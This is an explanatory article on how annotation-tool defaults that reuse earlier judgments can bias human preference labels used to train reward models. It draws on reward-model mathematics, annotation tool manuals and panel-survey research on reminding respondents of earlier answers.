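# How carry-forward defaults in annotation interfaces can bias human preference data for reward models

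## Preference labels, reward models and interfaces that reuse earlier judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of their responses. Annotators read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which is better, or how much better. Each record is a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses in agreement with these labels, then use the scores to train the language model or select among its outputs.

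Some annotation tools have a carry-forward default, which displays an answer that the labeler, a colleague or a model gave earlier and records it again unless the labeler changes it. This saves work when the earlier answer still applies. When it doesn't, the tool may still record it, and the dataset then contains a judgment that nobody made about the responses on the screen.

No published experiment appears to have tested a carry-forward default in pairwise preference labeling. The evidence comes from experiments on prefilled annotation forms, studies of how people judge model responses, and survey research, where interviewers have long reminded people of their earlier answers. It is unclear how far these findings apply to preference labels.

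### How comparisons become scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the usual training procedure to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022. A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

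In a sample from *Import LLM response evaluations annotations*, a user guide for the commercial annotation platform Labelbox, a customer complains that a week-old vacuum cleaner has broken. Response A apologizes at length, asks for the order number and mentions a replacement or a refund, depending on company policy. Response B takes three short sentences to ask for the order number and promise a quick replacement. The labeler picks A, B or a tie, and can write down a reason. Other tools ask how strongly the labeler prefers one response. *Pairwise Comparison Annotation*, a manual page for the annotation tool Potato, describes a slider from −3 ("A is much better") to 3 ("B is much better").

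A reward model reads a prompt and a response and produces one number, r. To connect these numbers with labels, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score means something only beside another score. Training then looks for parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all the pairs, the loss

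−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the short vacuum-cleaner reply (B) a score of 1.2 and the long one (A) a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted probability that a labeler chooses B is about 69 percent. If the next label is B, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If it is A, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.31 for a label of B and 0.69 for a label of A, so a label of A narrows the gap more than twice as strongly as a label of B widens it. If the only data were ten labels for this pair, eight for B and two for A, the best fit would be a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, where σ equals 0.8.

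The labeler's only input to the loss is which response was chosen, so a label left unchanged from last week has the same effect on the scores as one that took five minutes of thought.

Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several responses. Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, so faults in the labels still reach the language model. A reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, so a language model that trains against it for long enough starts to score higher without producing better responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this failure as inevitable to some degree.

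Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that the standard pipeline assumes that each person has a preference about a given response, that the labeling task captures it, and that combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept that these assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, particularly where one response is clearly better, but doubt them for ambiguous or value-laden questions. A carry-forward default bears mainly on the assumption that the task captures the preference, because a labeler can have a clear opinion that the form doesn't record.

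### Human labels beside AI judges in 2026

AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade responses, now do much of the labeling, largely because they are cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. People are still essential for tasks at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the ground truth that developers check AI judges against.

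Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe such a division of labor at RedNote, a Chinese content platform. The reward for their search model comes from fixed rules and AI judges, and human experts calibrate the judges with scores on separate criteria and overall pairwise rankings. One group of experts sees only the query and the answer. Another also sees the judge's reasoning and citations, which helps with subtle factual errors but might lead people to trust the judge too much. Senior experts decide where the two groups disagree. When developers collect fewer human labels and use them to calibrate AI judges, an error in one label may do more harm than before, because a judge can repeat it across everything it grades.

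### What makes a default carry forward

A carry-forward default counts doing nothing as agreeing with an earlier judgment, which may be on the screen or in the record. The clearest documented case is in Argilla's *Annotate a Feedback Dataset*, the manual for version 1 of a tool for collecting human feedback on text. Some questions have a suggestion already filled in. For a labeler who agrees with it, the manual's advice is that "there is nothing you need to do". When the labeler submits the form, the tool saves the unchanged suggestion as the labeler's response.

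A carry-forward default reuses an earlier judgment unless the annotator changes it. The slider in Potato starts at 0, the point for "Equal". This default may be harmful, but it doesn't reuse anyone's earlier judgment. Datature's *Video Copy Previous* does reuse earlier judgments, but not by default. It pastes in the previous video frame's annotations only when the annotator asks for them, and then asks for confirmation.

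It matters a good deal whose judgment the tool carries forward. Some tools carry forward the labeler's own judgment of the same thing. CVAT's *Track mode* describes how an annotator of a video draws a rectangle around an object and the tool continues it onto the following frames. The annotator edits the rectangle only where the object moves or changes shape, and the tool fills in the frames between. Other tools carry forward the labeler's own judgment of the previous thing. AnyLabeling's *Auto Use Last Label* describes a mode that gives every new object in an image the label of the last one. The text annotation tool INCEpTION has a similar property called "Remember", which copies a value into the next new annotation. INCEpTION's *Getting Started* recommends it for making many annotations of the same type in a row.

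The reused judgment may also be someone else's. Labelbox lets users load labels into a project from another platform or from previous projects when the labels "just need review rather than manual labeling effort". Its pre-labels, which are answers filled in before the labeler opens the form, can be model predictions or annotations from outside the platform. A Hugging Face course on using Argilla likewise loads a dataset's existing labels as suggestions, so the reader only has to review and correct them. The same field can therefore hold a model's prediction, another person's label or the labeler's own earlier answer, and a labeler has reason to trust these to very different degrees.

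How the tool presents the earlier judgment determines how likely the labeler is to notice that there was a question. With silent copying, as in AnyLabeling, the tool puts the old label on the new object without asking the labeler. A prefilled form shows the labeler both the question and the earlier answer. A reminder also asks the labeler to confirm the answer, with something like "Last time you preferred B. Is that still right?" Survey researchers call the reuse of earlier answers dependent interviewing, and much of their work concerns such reminders. A reminder is a carry-forward default only if the labeler can move on without replying and the old answer is kept.

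Keeping a suggested answer can take less effort than changing it. In Argilla, a labeler can accept a suggested ranking by pressing Enter to submit the form, but has to rearrange the responses to change it. Without a suggestion, the labeler has to place every response before the answer is complete. Four responses have 24 possible orders, excluding ties. A suggestion lets the labeler submit one of these with almost no effort, while the other 23 take about as much effort as before. Clarifai has a button that accepts all of a model's suggestions for an input above a chosen probability. This takes a click, so it falls just outside the definition, but one click can settle many questions. In AnyLabeling, a labeler changes the label by switching to edit mode and correcting the last object. The tool then gives the corrected label to the objects that follow, so a mistaken correction would spread just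 as easily.

Carried-over mistakes are easier to see in image and video tools than in preference tools. LabelMe, an image annotation program, has an option called keep-prev that keeps the previous image's annotation. In *Some questions regarding ~/.labelmerc settings and video data annotation*, a post on the project's forum, STRIVESS asked for something better after using keep-prev on video frames, because the region had to be moved by hand on every frame. This is one user's complaint, but it illustrates the difference, since an outline that has slipped off its object looks wrong at a glance. When a "Response B" label is wrongly carried over, it looks the same as a correct one, so the labeler can find the mistake only by reading both responses, which is the work the default was supposed to save.

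### What preference tools document

Two of the published interfaces for preference data can pre-fill the form with an earlier judgment. Argilla's suggestions work for ranking questions as well as ordinary labels. Labelbox's editor for RLHF data, described in the manual page *LLM human preference*, lets teams label from scratch or import pre-labels for a "warm start", and Labelbox documents the same kind of import for its chat editor, where labelers rank or select messages. Only Argilla's manual is explicit that a pre-filled answer left unchanged becomes the labeler's own. Potato's page on pairwise comparison describes no reuse of earlier judgments, and the basic template in Label Studio's *Pairwise Classification* asks the labeler to select one of two items, with no preset choice.

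None of these manuals describes a setting that carries a labeler's preference verdict over to the next comparison or the next turn of a conversation. The closest feature is Argilla's queue of submitted responses, which labelers can return to and modify. Unless they press a button to clear the response, they start from their own earlier answer to the same item.

The largest AI developers generally do not publish the interfaces their labelers use, so the absence of a carry-forward setting from public manuals is weak evidence about practice. The manuals do describe the features needed to create this default. A project manager who exports last month's preference labels and imports them as pre-labels has built a carry-forward default without writing any new software, though it is unknown how many do this.

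### Where earlier judgments recur in preference work

Preference labeling offers plenty of occasions for such a default, and they differ in what has changed since the earlier judgment.

| Occasion | Judgment that a tool could carry | What is different now |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn of the same conversation | The same labeler's verdict on the previous turn | The prompt and both responses |
| Relabeling after a guideline revision | The same or another labeler's verdict on the same pair | The standard for judging |
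| Ratings on several criteria | The same labeler's answer on the previous criterion | The question |
| A regenerated response | The same labeler's verdict on the old pair | One response, or both |
| Review queue | Another person's or a model's verdict on the same pair | Only the judge |

Defaults are easiest to defend in a review queue, where the reviewer sees the same pair and question as the first annotator and decides whether the earlier verdict is right. Even so, a reviewer who starts from a colleague's answer provides a weaker check than one who judges the pair without seeing it.

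Guideline revisions are more troublesome. Suppose the old guideline rewarded thoroughness, but under the new one, labelers should prefer the shorter of two adequate replies. In the vacuum-cleaner example, a labeler who chose the long Response A under the old rule should now choose B. But the screen looks the same as before, and it shows an answer the labeler remembers giving for good reasons. Many other pairs in the batch will keep the same verdict under either rule, which makes a default attractive but also makes the pairs that need a new verdict hard to spot.

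When a form asks for ratings on several criteria, it can carry a judgment from one criterion to the next within a single screen. Potato lets a project ask in turn which response is more fluent, which is more relevant and which is better overall. If the form filled in the later answers from the first, a fluent but irrelevant response could be labeled more relevant without the labeler intending it. An interface could also carry a verdict from one turn of a conversation to the next. When the same two models answer throughout, the one that did better at the start often keeps doing better, so the previous verdict is a reasonable guess, but the labeler gave it before the new responses existed.

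### Carrying a position and carrying a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, "the previous answer" can mean either the screen position the labeler chose or the text shown there. The sample annotation in Labelbox records the choice as "Response B". In Potato, clicking a tile outputs its letter, and a negative slider value means that the labeler preferred the item on the left. These records give a position, so identifying the preferred text also requires knowing which text was shown there.

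A default that copies the stored value therefore carries forward a position. If the right-hand response won last time, the form now shows the right-hand response as the winner. To carry forward the labeler's verdict instead, the tool has to track the content. When the same pair comes back, it can look up which text the labeler chose and mark that text wherever it now appears. When the responses are new, there is no verdict to carry forward, so the tool has to use something else, such as which model wrote the earlier winner.

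Many projects shuffle the sides on which the models' responses appear, so it matters whether a default carries forward the side or the model. If a labeler preferred model M's response in the first turn, when it was on the right, and the tool assigns the sides at random in the second, a default that carries forward "right" selects M's new response half of the time, whatever the two responses contain. Labels left at this default are close to random. A default that carries forward "M" selects M's new response every time, so labels left unchanged consistently favor M and whatever characterizes its writing, such as length or tone. If M stays on the right throughout, both defaults produce the same records, and no one can tell their effects apart afterwards.

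When a pair returns for relabeling, carrying forward the position of the preferred response is an error. If the responses have switched sides since the first round, the copied "Response B" now refers to the text that the labeler rejected. With random sides, this happens to about half of the pairs, and each is recorded with the opposite of the original judgment if the labeler leaves the default unchanged.

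### Effects that look similar

Position bias is a tendency to favor the response in a particular position, such as the left, regardless of its content. It can occur even when the form is blank. Randomizing which side each response appears on spreads the effect evenly over the two models, though it still leaves noise. Randomization does not protect against a carried-forward verdict, because the verdict stays with the response whichever side it appears on.

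Labelers can also repeat answers because of memory rather than the interface. Someone who recalls choosing B yesterday may choose B again today, out of conviction or a wish to seem consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues review a long line of research in which presentation order and irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices, partly because people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, a labeler who has just read an excellent response may find the next pair disappointing. These influences affect the labeler's judgment, whereas a default can fill a record even when the labeler has made no judgment.

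The cleanest way to separate the default's effect from memory, position bias and order effects is to randomly assign items to two versions of the form, one that displays the earlier judgment and one that is blank. The other influences are present in both versions, so an average difference between the labels comes from the default. That difference may still include some effect of memory, because a displayed answer may remind annotators of something they would not otherwise have recalled.

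Defaults also make consistency a less reliable sign of label quality. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that genuine preferences should be stable, and they recommend giving labelers the same item again in a later session to see whether their answers hold. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. But repeating an item tests stability only if labelers judge it afresh. If the form displays the first answer, a labeler who never changes it will appear perfectly consistent. A consistency filter would keep that labeler and might drop a more careful colleague who sometimes reconsiders.

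Two labelers might receive the same pair after a guideline revision, each with "Response B" already filled in from the previous round. One reads the new guideline and both responses, concludes that B is still better, and presses Enter. The other presses Enter without reassessing the pair. Their records are identical except for the labeler's name. Each record would produce a loss of 0.37 for the reward model in the earlier example and change its scores by the same amount, although only the first labeler made a new judgment.

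The time between opening and submitting the form is some help, since nobody reads two long responses in a second. But it can't settle individual cases, because an inattentive labeler may leave the page open over lunch, and a practiced one may need very little time for two short replies. An unread label may still be correct. If B is still the better response, both labelers have recorded the right answer, and the only loss is an independent second opinion that the project team believes it has. The labelers differ in what they would have submitted if B had become the worse response, which neither record shows.

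## Three errors: stale, anchored and under-updated labels

If B had become the worse response, the labeler who pressed Enter without reading would have submitted a stale label, one left unchanged although the judgment it records no longer holds. Labelers who do revise can still go wrong. Their label is anchored if they drift towards the answer on the screen, and under-updated if they move away from their old view in the right direction but by too little. Hiding the earlier answer should prevent anchoring, but it doesn't help a labeler who remembers the old judgment and is slow to give it up.

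### The pull of a displayed answer

Anchoring is easiest to define on a scale, such as Potato's slider, where a positive score favors B. Let x be the score that the labeler would give unaided, a the value that the form displays, and y the score that the labeler submits. For an anchored label,

y = (1 − w)x + wa, with w greater than 0.

The weight w is the fraction of the distance from x to a that the labeler's answer moves. Suppose a labeler would give the vacuum-cleaner pair a 2 on a blank form, but the form displays −2. The labeler submits 1 if w = 0.25 and −2 if w = 1. The displayed value need not be related to the pair. It could be last week's answer, a model's guess or a random number.

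Psychologists who study advice use the same formula. In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a person who first says 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. This person moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so w is 0.38. The experimenter knows x because the person stated it before seeing the advice. A carry-forward form shows a from the start, so it never records x, and w can only be estimated by comparing groups of labels.

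An average weight can also mislead. Himmelstein and Budescu point out that people in these experiments tend to fall into three groups: those who ignore the advice, those who adopt it outright and those who compromise. An average w of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way, or that a quarter of the people copied the advice and the rest ignored it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, covers 49 such studies with more than 100,000 observations. It found that compromise was the most common response overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, though results varied widely between studies. Adoption may be more common with a carry-forward default, because keeping the default takes no action.

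When the label is a plain choice between A and B, the pull changes it only by moving the labeler's score past zero. A labeler who would give 2 unaided and sees −2 still chooses B unless w exceeds 0.5. A labeler who leans only slightly towards B, at 0.5, and sees the same −2 switches to A once w exceeds 0.2. Anchoring should therefore change mostly close calls, and the resulting record is the same as that of a stale label.

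### Separating anchoring from under-updating

For an under-updated label, let x₀ be the labeler's old judgment and x₁ the judgment that the labeler should now reach. The submitted score is

y = x₀ + m(x₁ − x₀), with m between 0 and 1.

The label is stale if m is 0, meaning the labeler hasn't changed the rating, and fully revised if m is 1. This definition depends on getting x₁ right. A labeler who finds one small mistake in a response they had rated much better may be correct to change the rating by only one point, and that would not be under-updating.

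In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people revised their beliefs too little after strong evidence and too much after weak evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If labelers behave similarly, they may keep old verdicts after a major guideline change but overturn good ones after a minor clarification.

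Now suppose that the form displays the labeler's own earlier answer, so that a = x₀, and that the labeler's unaided judgment would be fully up to date, so that x = x₁. The formula for anchoring becomes

y = (1 − w)x₁ + wx₀ = x₀ + (1 − w)(x₁ − x₀),

which is the formula for under-updating with m = 1 − w. Say the labeler gave the vacuum-cleaner pair −2 under the old guideline, should give it 2 under the new one, and submits 1. Perhaps the −2 on the screen pulled the label back by a quarter of the distance. Or perhaps the labeler still half believes in the old rule and would have submitted 1 on a blank form too. The record fits both explanations equally well.

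The usual psychological definition of anchoring covers both anchored and under-updated labels. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) traces it to a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described people starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. That value may be irrelevant, or it may be the person's own partial calculation.

To separate the two errors, give each its own weight, with w for the displayed value and u for the labeler's old judgment:

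y = (1 − w − u)x₁ + ux₀ + wa.

When a equals x₀, a project team can estimate only the sum w + u from the data. Displaying a randomly chosen value separates the two, because that value is unrelated to the labeler's old or new judgment. Suppose half of the labelers see 3 and half see −3. If w is 0.25, their average scores will differ by 0.25 × 6, or 1.5 points. If the bias comes entirely from under-updating, the averages will be the same. The team can then estimate u by giving blank forms to labelers who judged the pair under the old guideline and to labelers who never did, and comparing their scores.

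*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts Tversky and Kahneman's best-known anchoring experiment. They rigged a wheel of numbers to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25 percent, and people who saw 65 estimated 45 percent. The 55-point gap on the wheel produced a 20-point gap in the answers, so w is about 0.36. The participants thought the wheel was random, so they had no good reason to use the number.

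However, a random number is a poor substitute for a believable earlier answer. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found that anchoring was strong overall but weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number. Labelers who ignore a random score might still follow one that looks like a colleague's considered opinion. It is also hard to predict how people will respond when they learn where the number came from. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) reported that anchoring became stronger, contrary to its hypothesis, as participants were told more about how the number had been chosen. If several people have already judged a pair, a project team could pick one of their real answers at random and display it. Labelers would then have reason to take the value seriously.

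Following a displayed value can be reasonable. Collins discusses an experiment in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class, after the experimenters told them that an AI model was 85 percent accurate. Its true accuracy was much lower, but Collins argues that participants who trusted it were reasonably using the information they had, and that "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for this. He adds that a pass-or-fail prediction can't show whether people adjusted from the model's answer or simply deferred to it; a choice between A and B can't show this either.

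Anchoring can even make individual labels more accurate, if the displayed answer is better than the one the labeler would have given, but it also makes the labels less independent. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers of a model that works with images and text had reward models rank the responses first to guide human annotators, and this made the evaluations more consistent and objective. But annotators who all move towards the same displayed ranking will agree with one another more, whether or not the ranking is right.

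### What makes a preference label out of date

A survey answer about someone's job goes out of date when the person changes jobs. It is less obvious what makes a preference label stale. The response may differ from the one the labeler read, the guideline may have changed, or the labeler may have changed their mind.

A changed response is the simplest case of a stale label, because the old verdict was about a different text. Even so, old judgments can keep some value. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stale preference" in a slightly different sense. At Amazon, human editors had corrected the output of older translation systems, producing pairs in which the corrected text was better than the raw one. A newer model now often translates better than either, though the corrected texts are still better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.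 The editors' judgments remain true of the texts they saw, so they don't need revising. A stale label would arise only if a tool attached the old verdict to a pair containing a new translation.

When Dhaipule and colleagues trained the newer model on these pairs with ordinary direct preference optimization, the share of Hindi translations that passed all their quality checks barely changed. A method that accounted for the age of the pairs raised it by 14.9 percentage points. Knowing that a judgment is old therefore helps, and a tool that saves a carried-forward verdict as new discards this information.

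Whether a guideline change makes a label stale depends on the labeler's role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to consider. In the second, evidence, annotators' labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers. In the third, authority, annotators decide on behalf of the wider population, and designers have reason to follow those decisions even when they disagree with them.

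Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". If such designers decide that short replies are better, every earlier label that conflicts with the new rule is immediately out of date, whatever the labelers think. The designers could correct the labels themselves, since on Coyne's account they have no reason not to overrule an annotator who disagrees with them.

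If we treat labels as evidence, a new guideline can't make a wrong dose right. A label about the dose goes out of date only when medical knowledge changes, though someone may also discover that it was wrong all along. A label about what a community finds offensive goes out of date when the community's standards shift, even if the guideline stays the same. If annotators judged accuracy under the old guideline and must judge brevity under the new one, the old label is still good evidence about accuracy, but not about brevity.

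When labels record decisions that annotators had the authority to make, editing the guideline doesn't cancel those decisions. They presumably stand until a group with the same authority decides again. A carry-forward default is hardest to justify for labels in this role because it counts a labeler's silence as a vote. These labels are valuable because a representative group made a decision, and a labeler who never considered the question hasn't made one.

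Labelers also change their minds when neither the responses nor the guideline has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), more than 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They answered six of the comparisons repeatedly over three to five sessions, without being shown their earlier choices. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with ten sessions, found changes of about 10 to 18 percent on controversial comparisons. On the uncontroversial ones in its second experiment, participants made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time.

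These are moral choices by members of the public, so the rates may not carry over to chatbot responses. But the studies raise the question of whether the later answer should replace the earlier one whenever someone labels the same item again. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

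Whether a labeler's new answer should replace the old one again depends on which of Coyne's roles applies. Under extension, a change of mind is an improvement only if it brings the labeler closer to the designers' view. Under evidence, two conflicting answers from the same person are two noisy readings, and it makes sense to keep both if nothing suggests that the second is better informed. Under authority, there is a strong case for replacing the old answer after a considered change of mind, but none after a slip at the end of a long session. In each case, a default that keeps the earlier answer determines the outcome without anyone having considered which answer to keep.

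### A simple model of wrong defaults

Once a project has defined the correct verdict, it can estimate how many wrong labels a default will leave in place. Suppose labelers return to the same pairs many times, and each time the form shows the last recorded verdict, A or B. Between one labeling and the next, the correct verdict flips with probability c. Labelers leave a wrong default in place with probability q, because they don't notice the error or don't bother to change it. For now, assume labelers never change a correct default.

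Let e be the share of labels that are wrong after one round. At the next round, the default can be wrong in two ways. Either the label was already wrong and the correct verdict hasn't flipped, which has probability e(1 − c), or the label was right and the correct verdict has flipped, which has probability (1 − e)c. These add up to c + (1 − 2c)e. A wrong label whose correct verdict flips becomes right by luck. Labelers leave a share q of the wrong defaults in place, so the new share of wrong labels is

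q(c + (1 − 2c)e).

Over many rounds, the share of wrong labels settles at the value s for which this expression equals e. Solving for it gives

s = cq / (1 − (1 − 2c)q).

Nobody appears to have measured q for pairwise preference labels. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) reports that respondents in a German survey let 64.3 percent of wrong reminders about welfare benefits stand. This paragraph uses that share as q (0.643), as an illustration only. If 5 percent of correct verdicts flip between labelings, about 8 percent of labels are wrong in the long run. If 10 percent flip (c = 0.10), about 13 percent are wrong. Starting from perfect labels, the share of wrong labels in the second case rises quickly toward that level, reaching about 6 percent after one round, 10 percent after two and 11 percent after three.

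When the default comes from an unrelated previous pair, the old verdict is right half the time, so c is 0.5 and about 32 percent of labels are wrong. The same applies when the default copies a screen position and the tool shuffles the sides.

Labelers also make mistakes on blank forms, so a fair comparison needs an error rate for those. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in 74 percent of those where they had originally called one response much better. If the correct verdict stayed the same and each labeling was independently wrong with probability f, the two labelings would disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). Disagreement of 32 percent then implies that f is about 20 percent, and 26 percent implies about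 15 percent. These are rough estimates from very few people, and some of the disagreement may reflect a real change of mind or a second answer of "about the same".

With f at 15 percent, the default does better than a blank form only while s is below 0.15. Setting s equal to f and solving for c gives the break-even point:

c = f(1 − q) / (q(1 − 2f)) ≈ 0.12.

The carry-forward default leaves fewer wrong labels than a blank form if fewer than about 12 percent of correct verdicts flip between labelings, and more if a larger share flip. The threshold is the same for one round of relabeling or many, provided the original labels came from blank forms with the same error rate.

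The result is sensitive to the assumption that labelers never overturn a correct default. This is generous to the default, because it means that a person who errs 15 percent of the time on a blank form makes no mistakes at all when the displayed answer is right. Let d be the probability that a labeler changes a correct default to a wrong answer. The long-run share of wrong labels becomes

s = (d + (q − d)c) / (1 − (q − d)(1 − 2c)).

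If labelers ignore the default completely, q, d and s all equal f. The table shows the results with q still at 0.643.

| Share of correct verdicts that flip between labelings | Wrong labels if d = 0 | Wrong labels if d = 2% | Wrong labels if d = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 12% | 22% |
| 10% | 13% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 33% | 36% |

With d at 2 percent, the break-even point falls from about 12 percent to about 8 percent. Once d exceeds about 6 percent, the blank form is better even if correct verdicts never flip. In Eggs and Jäckle's data, 6 of the 74 respondents with a correct reminder (8 percent) rejected it. That rate is probably too high for ordinary respondents, because all 74 had misreported their benefits in the previous interview and some seem to have done so again. Still, it suggests that d may be large enough to matter.

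The rates are unlikely to be constant either. In the same survey, respondents let 80 percent of wrong reminders stand when their benefits had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, and 48 percent when they had ended 14 or more months before it. If q were 80 percent for half of the pairs in a labeling project and 48 percent for the other half, the average would still be about 64 percent. But with c at 0.10 and no false corrections, about 15 percent of labels would be wrong in the long run, compared with 13 percent when q is the same for every pair. The extra errors come from pairs whose mistakes are hard to see, because their wrong labels accumulate from round to round.

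The value of c may also jump, because a guideline revision can reverse many verdicts at once, followed by months without changes. If a revision reverses 30 percent of the verdicts in a set of correct labels, and there are no further changes or false corrections, about 19 percent of the labels are still wrong after the first review, 12 percent after the second and 8 percent after the third.

Even below the break-even point, the default's errors are concentrated among pairs whose correct verdict has just flipped. With c at 0.05 and no false corrections, only about 8 percent of all labels are wrong in the long run. But the default leaves about 59 percent of the just-flipped pairs wrong, while a blank form would leave 15 percent. After a guideline revision, the project is paying people to find those pairs.

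## What surveys learned from reminding people of their earlier answers

Panel surveys also measure change, by asking the same people about their jobs, benefits and income every few months or every year. When interviewers ask every question afresh, they record far more change than took place. Reminding people of their earlier answers reduces this excess, and survey researchers have spent decades testing whether the reminders also hide real changes.

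This evidence applies only indirectly to preference labels, since it mostly concerns facts, such as whether someone has a temporary contract. But researchers can sometimes check answers about facts against employer or government records, which don't exist for preferences.

### Why fresh questions overstate change

A small error rate distorts a measure of change more than a measure of the current state. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question at two interviews, and 5 percent of the answers are wrong each time, independently. The earlier formula for disagreement between two labelings, 2f(1 − f), implies that 9.5 percent of people whose situation has stayed the same will seem to have changed. If 2 percent of people really change between the interviews, the survey records a change for about 11 percent, and more than four in five of these changes are spurious.

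Callegaro's *Seam Effects in Longitudinal Surveys* reviews the best-known symptom. Interviewers often ask about every month since their last visit. An interview in May might cover January to April, and the next, in September, might cover May to August. When researchers join the two interviews into one history, the recorded changes cluster between April and May, the only neighboring months covered by different interviews. Researchers call this boundary the seam and the clustering the seam effect.

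In 1983 and 1984, interviewers for the US Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) visited people every four months. In the data, people joined Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, almost eight times as often at the "seam" between the months covered by one interview and the next as between other months. The interview dates could not have affected when people actually joined.

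Callegaro also describes a study that compared SIPP answers with official records for seven assistance programs. Within a single interview, respondents reported 38 percent fewer changes than the records showed. At the seam, they reported 802 percent more, or about nine times as many. People tend to give one answer for all the months an interview covers, because they have forgotten when something changed or find it easier to repeat an answer than to remember. A change that happened in February may then appear at the seam instead.

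Survey staff introduce some of the spurious change. In the first two rounds of the British Household Panel Survey, 32 percent of employees who had stayed in the same job received a different occupation code the second time. Usually the respondent had described the job in different words, or the coders had classified the same description differently.

### How interviewers remind people

*Dependent Interviewing* (Jäckle, 2006) classifies the ways surveys use earlier answers. In a proactive design, respondents are reminded of their earlier answer before they are asked the question. In a reactive design, they answer first and are reminded afterwards, usually only if the two answers conflict. The table adapts some of Jäckle's examples.

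| Design | What the interviewer might say | What the respondent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive: "remind, continue" | "Last time, you were receiving housing benefit. For which months since then have you received it?" | Answer the full question |
| Proactive: "remind, confirm" | "Our records show that you were working part-time when we last spoke. Is that correct?" | Check the earlier answer |
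| Proactive: "remind, still" | "Last time, you were working as a nurse. Are you still doing that?" | Say whether anything has changed |
| Reactive | After a fresh answer that leaves out housing benefit: "You received housing benefit in the past. Have you received it since we last spoke?" | Settle the conflict |

With a reactive question, people give a new answer before the old one can influence it. However, this takes more time, and people may not like having their answers questioned.

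Surveys adopted reminders partly to save effort. Respondents complain about answering the same questions when nothing has changed, and a yes can replace a long description. When a respondent says yes to a "remind, still" question, interviewers often skip the follow-up questions, and the survey reuses the earlier answers and codes. In an experiment at the University of Essex, this cut by two thirds the number of job and industry descriptions that staff had to code.

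These reminders require a reply, so they aren't carry-forward defaults, but one reply can carry forward many details the respondent wasn't asked about. A person who confirms that they are still a nurse at the same hospital may have become a manager, and Jäckle considers it an open question which job details a survey can safely assume are unchanged. A preference tool would run the same risk if one click on "still agree" kept an overall verdict and separate ratings for accuracy, tone and length.

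### Evidence that reminders help

In the Essex experiment, the university's Institute for Social and Economic Research (ISER) interviewed 1,033 people in early 2003, about a year and a half after it had last interviewed them. ISER had randomly assigned them to fresh questions, reactive questions or proactive reminders. In *Dependent Interviewing and Seam Effects in Work History Data*, Jäckle and Lynn (2004) used the answers to reconstruct each person's moves between jobs, unemployment and inactivity (such as retirement, study or caring for family). The groups with fresh and reactive questions gave similar results, so Jäckle and Lynn combined them.

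At the seam, 32 percent of people appeared to change status without a proactive reminder, compared with 9 percent with one. In other months the rate was about 2 percent in both groups. Changes at the seam made up half of all recorded changes without the reminder and a fifth with it. If changes had been spread evenly over the months, that share would have been about a twentieth. The reminder reduced the rate at the seam much more for people with jobs (from 53 to 6 percent) than for people without (from 15 to 11 percent).

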